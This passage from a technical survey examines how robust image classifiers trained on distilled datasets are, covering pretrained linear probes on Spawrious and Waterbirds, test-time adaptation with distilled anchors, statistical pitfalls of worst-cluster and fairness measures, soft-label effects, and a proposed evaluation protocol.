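A pretrained network changes the problem much more than augmentation does, because the user no longer has to learn visual features from a handful of synthetic images. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* distils for this situation. The pretrained network $\phi$ stays fixed, and the user trains only a linear classifier $W$ on its features, known as a linear probe. The method draws a random $W$, computes the classification loss on real and on synthetic images, and changes the synthetic images to reduce

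$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \cos\left(\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{real}}}{\partial W},\; \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{syn}}}{\partial W}\right)$$

On ordinary test images, a linear probe on DINO-v2 reaches 75.0% accuracy when trained on one synthetic image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, compared with 83.0% when trained on all 1.3 million images.

The harder test is Spawrious, the dataset of four dog breeds with misleading backgrounds. In training, bulldogs appear in forests, corgis in deserts, dachshunds on mountains and labradors in snow. The test set reshuffles these pairs, for example putting bulldogs on mountains and corgis in forests. Each breed's test background belonged to a different breed in training, so a model that looked only at backgrounds would get every image wrong. All the small sets in the table have one image per class.

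| Training set | DINO-v2 | CLIP | EVA-02 | MoCo-v3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full data | 78.1% | 50.4% | 50.1% | 35.8% |
| Distilled | 80.8% | 43.1% | 36.5% | 32.7% |
| Real image nearest the class average | 80.2% | 44.8% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| Random real image | 68.1% | 46.2% | 33.3% | 31.8% |

The choice of pretrained network matters far more than the choice of training set. With DINO-v2, four distilled images do about as well as the full data, and both score more than 40 points higher than any training set does with MoCo-v3. A distilled set used with DINO-v2 therefore needs almost no robustness of its own on this test.

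A pretrained network can also make things worse. EVA-02 scores 13.6 points lower when trained on the distilled set than on the full data. The small sets of real images lose almost as much or more, so the cause is probably the tiny number of images and not distillation. The distilled sets also lose their usual advantage on Spawrious, where they only match the real images nearest the class average. On ImageNet-100, they beat those images by 6.6 points on average over the four networks. The paper suggests that the synthetic images may take on the biases of the network used to create them.

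The contrast between the dogs distilled with DINO-v2 and the backgrounds distilled with MoCo-v3 supports that explanation. The reason lies in the gradient. For a single image $x$ with label $y$ and predicted probabilities $p$, it is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = (p - y)\,\phi(x)^\top$$

so the image affects the distillation only through its features $\phi(x)$. If a network's features represent the background strongly and the dog weakly, a synthetic background is enough to match the gradient. The distilled images therefore give a warning before deployment, without any shifted test data. They exaggerate a little, since MoCo-v3's 35.8% on the full data is well above the zero that backgrounds alone would give.

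The paper does not report whether Spawrious images distilled with DINO-v2 could teach a MoCo-v3 probe to ignore backgrounds. On ImageNet-1K, images distilled with DINO-v2 transfer well to a MoCo-v3 probe, which scores 60.0% when trained on them and 63.2% when trained on images distilled with MoCo-v3. The full-data result on Spawrious is discouraging, though, because the MoCo-v3 probe did badly even when trained on the full set of real dog images.

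These results warrant some caution because the paper stopped training each probe once its test accuracy had not improved for 50 epochs, so the shifted test images influenced all of them. The Waterbirds figures also mean very little. Landbirds make up 77.8% of the standard Waterbirds test set, so a probe that always answered "landbird" would do about as well as the probes trained on one distilled image per class with CLIP (77.9%), EVA-02 (78.0%) and MoCo-v3 (77.8%). Only DINO-v2, at 82.1%, is clearly above that level, and it reaches 95.5% with the full data.

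### Adapting to the test images

Test-time adaptation attempts the repair while the model is in use. It keeps updating the model's weights on the unlabelled images the model receives, for example by making its predictions more confident. Over a long stream of changing conditions, this can reduce accuracy, because the model trains on its own wrong predictions and gradually loses what it learned in earlier training.

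Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Distill Once, Adapt Life-Long*, use distilled images to limit the damage. Their method, DO-ALL, distils the original training data once, before deployment. It stores each synthetic image together with the original model's soft label and features for it, and calls the bundle an anchor. During use, it works alongside an existing adaptation method:

1. Match each incoming image to the anchor with the most similar features.
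2. Update the model so that its predictions on the matched anchors stay close to the stored soft labels and its features for the new images stay close to those for the anchors.
3. Blend each new image with its anchor and train the model to give a correspondingly blended prediction.
4. Find the groups of weights whose latest changes did harm, and move them part of the way back to their original values.

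For the last step, DO-ALL estimates how much the changes to a group of weights raised the loss on the anchors:

$$\text{harm} = \sum_{p}\left( g_p\,\Delta_p + \tfrac{1}{2} h_p\,\Delta_p^2 \right)$$

Here $\Delta_p$ is the change in weight $p$, $g_p$ is the gradient of the anchor loss, and $h_p$ is a running average of squared gradients that stands in for the curvature.

Jang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, using a stream of 5,000 images for each of the 15 corruptions in turn. The original model, a ResNet-50, classifies 18.0% of images correctly without adaptation. The table shows accuracy, converted from their error rates.

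| Adaptation method | Alone | With distilled anchors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMT | 40.2% | 42.6% |
| EATA | 42.0% | 43.4% |
| ROID | 45.5% | 46.4% |
| ASR | 45.7% | 46.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from adaptation. The anchors add another 0.6 to 2.4 points, which is small but larger than the variation between runs. On CCC, a benchmark that streams 7.5 million gradually changing images, the anchors raised ROID's accuracy from 13.2% to 15.5% at the hardest level, but that gain is about the size of the variation between runs. The gains at the two easier levels were 0.4 points.

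The distilled images themselves seem to matter, since anchors made by distillation helped more than anchors chosen by coreset selection, and sets with higher clean accuracy gave larger gains. Matching also matters. With RMT, random anchors lowered accuracy by 0.4 points and the least similar ones lowered it by 2.1. Very few images can be enough, since one per class gave ROID almost all the benefit of ten.

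None of this shows that adaptation can repair a model trained on a distilled set, because the ResNet-50 was trained on full ImageNet. A model trained only on distilled images would probably be harder to adapt, because adaptation depends on the model's own predictions being right fairly often. At 10 images per class, even a recent distilled version of ImageNet-1K gives only about 40% accuracy on clean images. The direct test would be to train a ResNet-50 on such a set and run EATA or ROID on the same corrupted stream, with and without the anchors.

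## Which tests and worst-group measures to use

At least seven measures exist for comparing the robustness of compressed training sets, and the same set can look robust on one and fragile on another.

| Measure | What it detects | What it needs | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over the 15 standard corruptions | General loss under noise, blur, weather and digital damage | Public test files | A good average can hide one very bad type |
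| Home-made noise and blur | Loss under one or two changes | A few lines of code | The result depends on a strength that papers may not state |
| Accuracy on a left-out domain | Failure on a new style or source | Several domains, and a new distillation for each | Domains differ greatly in difficulty |
| Worst-class accuracy | Classes that compression sacrifices | Class labels only | It misses groups inside a class |
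| Worst-group accuracy | Reliance on a known spurious feature | A group label for every test image | It covers only the groups that someone labelled |
| Cluster-min | Weakness on images with certain colours | Only the test images | Chance alone puts it below the average |
| Fairness gap | Unequal accuracy for groups within a class | Group labels | It shrinks when the model guesses |

### Standard and home-made corruptions

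The standard benchmarks fix the type and strength of each corruption, so results from different papers are at least measured on the same images. Vahidian and colleagues made their own noisy and blurred images and do not state how strong the noise or blur was. Blur lowered IDC's score by 19.2 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 0.9 on ImageNet-10, which is no more than the variation between runs. The ImageNet-10 images are four times as wide, so the same blur would remove less of their detail, and the ImageNet-10 test may hardly have measured robustness to blur.

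An average over the standard corruptions should be accompanied by results for each corruption type, so that readers can exclude brightness and contrast if the training augmentations also changed them. IDC's usual augmentations change both, according to *You Only Condense Once* (2023).

Standard corruption tests seldom include random photographs as a baseline. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026), a study of how soft labels affect comparisons between training sets, is an exception. On Mini-ImageNet-C, a smaller relative of ImageNet-C, a model trained on SRe2L's images at 50 IPC reached 3.6% accuracy, and one trained on a class-balanced random subset reached 11.7%. On clean ImageNet-1K with ordinary labels, the scores were 9.8% and 28.5%. The random subset's accuracy was about three times as high in both cases. If the corrupted test also used ordinary labels,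 SRe2L's set is weak even without corruption, and corruption harms it little more than it harms the random subset.

### How Cluster-min forms its groups

Vahidian and colleagues compute Cluster-min by running K-means on the test images with ten clusters. They treat each image as a list of raw red, green and blue values. K-means starts with ten centres, assigns every image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the assignments settle. It looks for clusters $C_k$ with centres $\mu_k$ that make this sum small:

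$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} \sum_{x \in C_k} \|x - \mu_k\|^2$$

Two images are close in this space if they have similar colours in the same places. A white dog on snow will probably be in the same cluster as a white aeroplane against a pale sky, while the same dog photographed at night will be in another. These clusters matter to someone who expects many dark or washed-out pictures. They are unlikely to match the groups people usually worry about, such as patients at one hospital or women with a particular hair colour.

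Colour clusters can also completely hide reliance on a spurious feature. For example, a test set might have equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, with 95% of each on their usual background, and the clustering might split it exactly into land scenes and water scenes. A model that classifies by background alone would be right on 95% of each cluster, so its Cluster-min would be 95%. But it would misclassify every waterbird on land, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

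Class difficulty can also affect a cluster's score. Every cluster contains all the classes, but the proportions can differ, so a cluster with many cats may score badly because cats are hard to recognise, whatever colours the images have.

### How low the worst cluster falls by chance

Even if a model were equally good on all ten clusters, one would have the lowest measured accuracy by chance. Vahidian and colleagues do not estimate this effect, so the estimates below are new calculations from their accuracies.

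For a cluster of $n$ images with a true accuracy of $p$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so ten equal clusters would have 1,000 each. At IDC's accuracy of 67.5%, the standard error of each cluster's accuracy is 1.5 points. The lowest of ten independent normal values is on average 1.54 standard errors below their mean, so chance alone would put the worst cluster about 2.3 points below the overall accuracy.

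The calculation for ImageNet-10 depends on the number of test images, which Vahidian and colleagues do not give. It is very probably 500, because test images usually come from ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 images, or 50 for each of 1,000 classes. Accuracies on other ten-class subsets in *DD-RobustBench* are consistent with this, since they move in steps of 0.2 points, which is one image in 500. *Multisize Dataset Condensation* (2024) gives 50,000 as the test size for ImageNet-10, but this appears to be the whole validation set.

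With 500 images, each cluster has about 50. The table compares the reported gap between clean accuracy and Cluster-min with the gap expected by chance, both in percentage points.

| Training set, 10 IPC | CIFAR-10, by chance | CIFAR-10, reported | ImageNet-10, by chance | ImageNet-10, reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random images | 2.4 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 15.7 |
| GLaD | 2.4 | 6.5 | 10.9 | 16.0 |
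| GLaD with CVaR | 2.4 | 3.5 | 10.8 | 8.1 |
| IDC | 2.3 | 4.2 | 9.7 | 11.4 |
| IDC with CVaR | 2.3 | 3.6 | 9.5 | 8.9 |

On CIFAR-10, all the reported gaps are larger than chance alone would produce on average, so some clusters are probably harder than others. But chance could account for about half of IDC's gap. On ImageNet-10, two of the five gaps are smaller than the average gap expected from chance. Even a gap as large as IDC's 11.4 points would appear roughly a quarter of the time if all ten clusters were equally hard.

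This weakens what looked like the CVaR method's clearest success, which was to narrow GLaD's gap on ImageNet-10 from 16.0 to 8.1 points. Both models were tested on the same images, so some of the random error cancels out, but how much depends on which images each model got wrong. The result needs to be repeated on a larger test set.

K-means also produces clusters of unequal size. Accuracy on a cluster of 20 ImageNet-10 images has a standard error of about 10 points, so the gaps expected by chance are probably larger than those in the table. Using more clusters also widens the expected gap. With 20 equal clusters on CIFAR-10, the gap for IDC would grow from 2.3 to 3.9 points with no change in the model.

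Averaging over repeated training runs reduces the variation from starting weights and the order of the training images, but not the error from having few images in a test cluster, because every run uses the same test images. If the worst cluster contains several unusually difficult photographs, its accuracy will be low in every run. For IDC's worst ImageNet-10 cluster, the reported variation between runs is 1.0 point, while the standard error from having only 50 test images is 6.3 points.

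Clean accuracy has the same problem on a smaller scale. For IDC on ImageNet-10, the variation between runs is 0.6 points and the standard error from 500 test images is 2.0 points. A comparison of two models depends on the images that only one of them gets right. If these make up 20% of the 500, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{0.2/500}$, or 2.0 points. Adding CVaR to IDC gained 1.8 points on this test, which is less than that standard error.

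### Classes, labelled groups and fairness gaps

Worst-class accuracy can show that a method with good average accuracy does poorly on at least one class, as it did for Dynamic Uncertainty. Vysogorets and colleagues also report the accuracy gap between the best and worst classes and the standard deviation of accuracy across classes. Both can improve because the best classes get worse, so neither can replace worst-class accuracy.

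A model's worst-class accuracy is also low partly by chance. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with 100 test images each, so a model with a true accuracy of 70% on every class would still be expected to score more than 11 points lower on its worst class. DRoP raised worst-class accuracy on this dataset from 35.8% to 45.4%, a gain of about twice the standard error for one class. There is stronger evidence for the improvement in DRoP's other results, where it beat training on the full data on all the class-robustness measures for every pairing of model and dataset that Vysogorets and colleagues tested.

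Worst-group accuracy with labelled groups is the most direct test for a known shortcut. The average reported next to it depends on how the groups are weighted, and a test set may contain them in different proportions from the training set. For Waterbirds, Vysogorets and colleagues follow the usual practice of weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. A model that gets 98% of birds right on their usual background and 40% on the other would then average about 95%, compared with 69% under equal weights.

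This weighting also explains why DRoP's average on Waterbirds falls sharply once 40% or less of the data remains. Its smaller training sets favour the minority groups, which have little weight in the average.

A model that only guesses can score well on the equalised odds difference, the fairness gap that Moslemi and colleagues use. The gap can also stay the same as a model improves. For DM on the coloured digits, accuracy rises from 26.2% to 59.6% to 71.1% as the set grows from 10 to 50 to 100 images per class, but one bad combination of digit and colour keeps the gap at 100 points.

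Very small gaps are hard to interpret because chance alone produces some gap, even when a model is equally accurate on every group. Suppose the coloured-digit test uses MNIST's standard 10,000 test images, spread evenly over ten digits and ten colours, so that each combination has about 100 images. A model with a true accuracy of 97% on every combination would still show a largest gap of roughly seven or eight points. COBRA's gap with DM at 50 IPC is 8.1 points, which is about what equal accuracy would produce on such a test.

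### Soft labels

Two training sets may score differently because researchers trained the models differently, rather than because of the sets themselves. Soft labels have the largest effect on ImageNet-1K. Dey and colleagues measured this effect by training ResNet-18 networks on the same images with ordinary labels, with one fixed soft label per image, and with a new soft label for every augmented copy of an image. Large-scale distillation papers usually test their sets with a new soft label for every copy.

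These are clean accuracies at 50 images per class (IPC). RDED joins patches from real photographs, using patches that a trained network classifies confidently. The examples in the EL2N coreset have a level of difficulty suited to the coreset's size.

| Training set | Ordinary labels | One soft label per image | New soft label per augmented copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SRe2L | 9.8% | 27.6% | 52.6% |
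| D4M | 21.6% | 44.3% | 58.1% |
| RDED | 38.5% | 38.8% | 54.4% |
| Random photographs | 28.5% | 48.5% | 58.1% |
| EL2N coreset | 38.1% | 48.8% | 59.2% |

The best and worst sets are almost 29 points apart with ordinary labels, but less than seven apart with a new soft label for every copy, and RDED falls from first place to fourth. A full-data model trained with the same amount of computation reaches 62.5%, which leaves little room for a better set of images to help.

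To explain this, Dey and colleagues adapted the EL2N difficulty score to soft labels. Let $p$ be the network's predicted probabilities, $q$ the teacher's, and $T$ the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes. The score is an average over training:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|p(x) - q(x)\|_2$$

The scores vary widely from image to image with ordinary labels but are similar with soft labels, where most images affect training by similar amounts and the choice of images matters less.

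The small-scale methods show the same pattern. On TinyImageNet at 10 IPC, trajectory matching reached 20.1% with ordinary labels, and random photographs reached 6.9%. With fixed soft labels, both reached 26.1%.

*DD-Ranking* (2025), a benchmark for comparing distillation methods, reaches a similar conclusion with a different design. Among the 13 methods it compares, some train for 300 epochs and others for 1,000, batch sizes range from 100 to 1,024, and optimisers, labels and augmentations differ. It therefore also trains a model on random photographs using each method's own recipe. The improvement over random (IOR) is the difference in accuracy between the models trained on distilled and random data. Hard-label recovery (HLR) is how far accuracy with the distilled set falls below accuracy with the full data when both use ordinary labels.

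On CIFAR-10 at 10 images per class (IPC), MTT beats random photographs by 30.9 points, while SRe2L does worse than random by 5.7. On ImageNet-1K, all seven methods tested do worse than random photographs at both 10 and 50 IPC. SRe2L does worst, trailing by 15.6 points at 10 IPC and 13.2 at 50. A model trained on images of pure noise with soft labels can still do much better than guessing.

The benchmark combines the two numbers, written as fractions, into a label-robust score:

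$$\alpha = \lambda\,\text{IOR} - (1-\lambda)\,\text{HLR}, \qquad \text{score} = 100\% \times \frac{e^{\alpha} - e^{-1}}{e - e^{-1}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the setting used for the published results, the score can fall even when a distilled set gets closer to the full data. When MTT's CIFAR-10 set grows from 10 to 50 IPC, its shortfall against the full data shrinks from 23.7 to 16.5 points, but its score drops from 28.4 to 27.8 because the results from random photographs improve even more. The two numbers are easier to interpret separately.

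The two studies disagree about DATM, a trajectory-matching method that optimises soft labels together with the images. On TinyImageNet at 10 IPC, *DD-Ranking* puts it 14.2 points ahead of random photographs. Dey and colleagues found a lead of only 2.4 points after replacing DATM's learned labels with a teacher's and giving the random photographs the same kind of label. Much of DATM's advantage may therefore lie in its labels, although the two studies' recipes also differ. The larger figure is relevant to someone who receives the labels with the images and can use both, but the smaller one is a better guide to the quality of the images.

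### Augmentation, test network and storage

Whether a distilled set beats random photographs can depend on augmentation. *DD-Ranking* reports that removing augmentation lowers RDED's accuracy on ImageNet-1K at 10 images per class from 42.0% to 15.3%, but moves RDED from 0.6 points behind random photographs to 5.6 points ahead.

Two studies can disagree even when they use the same labels, network and set size. For 50 random ImageNet-1K photographs per class, with ordinary labels and ResNet-18, Mittal and colleagues report 39.2% and Dey and colleagues report 28.5%. The best distilled sets scored similarly, 39.3% in the first study and 38.5% (RDED) in the second. Distilled sets therefore matched random photographs in the first study and beat them by ten points in the second almost entirely because the baselines differed.

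The network used for testing also affects accuracy. *DANCE* (2024) lists IDC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 10 images per class as 67.5% with the small convolutional network used for distillation, 63.5% with ResNet-10 and 61.6% with DenseNet-121. In the ImageNet-10 comparison by Vahidian and colleagues, IDC and GLaD were both tested with ResNet-10, but IDC also used it for distillation, while GLaD used a convolutional network. This may have favoured IDC, though probably not by enough to explain its 22-point lead.

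Changing the network can also shrink a fairness gap because the new network classifies poorly. Moslemi and colleagues trained four networks on a DM set of digits with coloured backgrounds. The gap was 100 points with three of them and 60 with AlexNet, whose accuracy was 13.5%, close to chance for ten classes.

Packing smaller images into the space of full-size ones gives some methods more training images at the same IPC. For IDC on ImageNet-10, Vahidian and colleagues fitted 90 images per class into the space of ten. Packing random photographs the same way would separate the effect of packing from that of distillation.

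IPC also doesn't count the space soft labels take up. A recipe that stores a new label in each of 300 epochs needs 300,000 probabilities for one ImageNet-1K image, while the image itself, at 224 × 224 pixels, has 150,528 colour values. The alternative is to keep the teacher network and compute the labels during training.

### A protocol for comparing training sets

No single measure covers every kind of shift, but a few rules would make most comparisons much easier to trust.

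1. Train on the full data and on several random subsets, both at the same storage budget and at larger sizes. The larger subsets supply the trend needed to calculate effective robustness. Full-data results should state the amount of training. In the ImageNet-1K tests by Dey and colleagues, the full-data model reached 41.9% with the computation of a 10 IPC run and 65.9% with that of a 100 IPC run.

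2. Use one training recipe for every set, with ordinary labels for the main result and equal effort spent on tuning. If a method needs its own recipe, train on random photographs with that recipe too, as *DD-Ranking* does. Show accuracy at several training lengths, because Dey and colleagues found that some distilled sets kept improving after coresets had levelled off. Repeat the test on at least one other network, and count labels and any stored generator in the budget.

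3. Run all 15 standard corruptions at all five severities and publish the results by type and severity. Keep the corruptions out of distillation and training, and mark any that resemble the augmentations. For new styles, leave out one domain at a time and give each result separately, since SGS gained 5.8 points on photographs in PACS but only 0.5 on paintings.

4. Give absolute accuracy next to every drop or fairness gap. DC lost almost nothing under corruption at 1 IPC, but its accuracy was only 28%. Check the clean scores with particular care, because one doubtful figure changed the outcome of the comparison between C²R and the CVaR method.

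5. Use labelled groups where they exist, and state how the average weights them. Where there are no labels, report worst-class accuracy and treat Cluster-min as a supplement. Fix the clusters in advance and publish them. To remove the bias from picking the lowest score, choose the worst cluster on half of the test images and report its accuracy on the other half.

6. State the number of test images in each group and give an interval that reflects it. At 60% accuracy, a 95% interval is about ten points either way for a group of 100 images and three points for a group of 1,000. For a comparison between two sets, resample the test images and recalculate the difference each time, using the same images for both models. Report the variation between training runs separately.

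7. Choose all settings on separate validation data and keep the test groups out of the choice. Vysogorets and colleagues set DRoP's class quotas this way. The settings that Vahidian and colleagues use in their main experiments are the ones that did best on the test images, so their gains may be somewhat too high.
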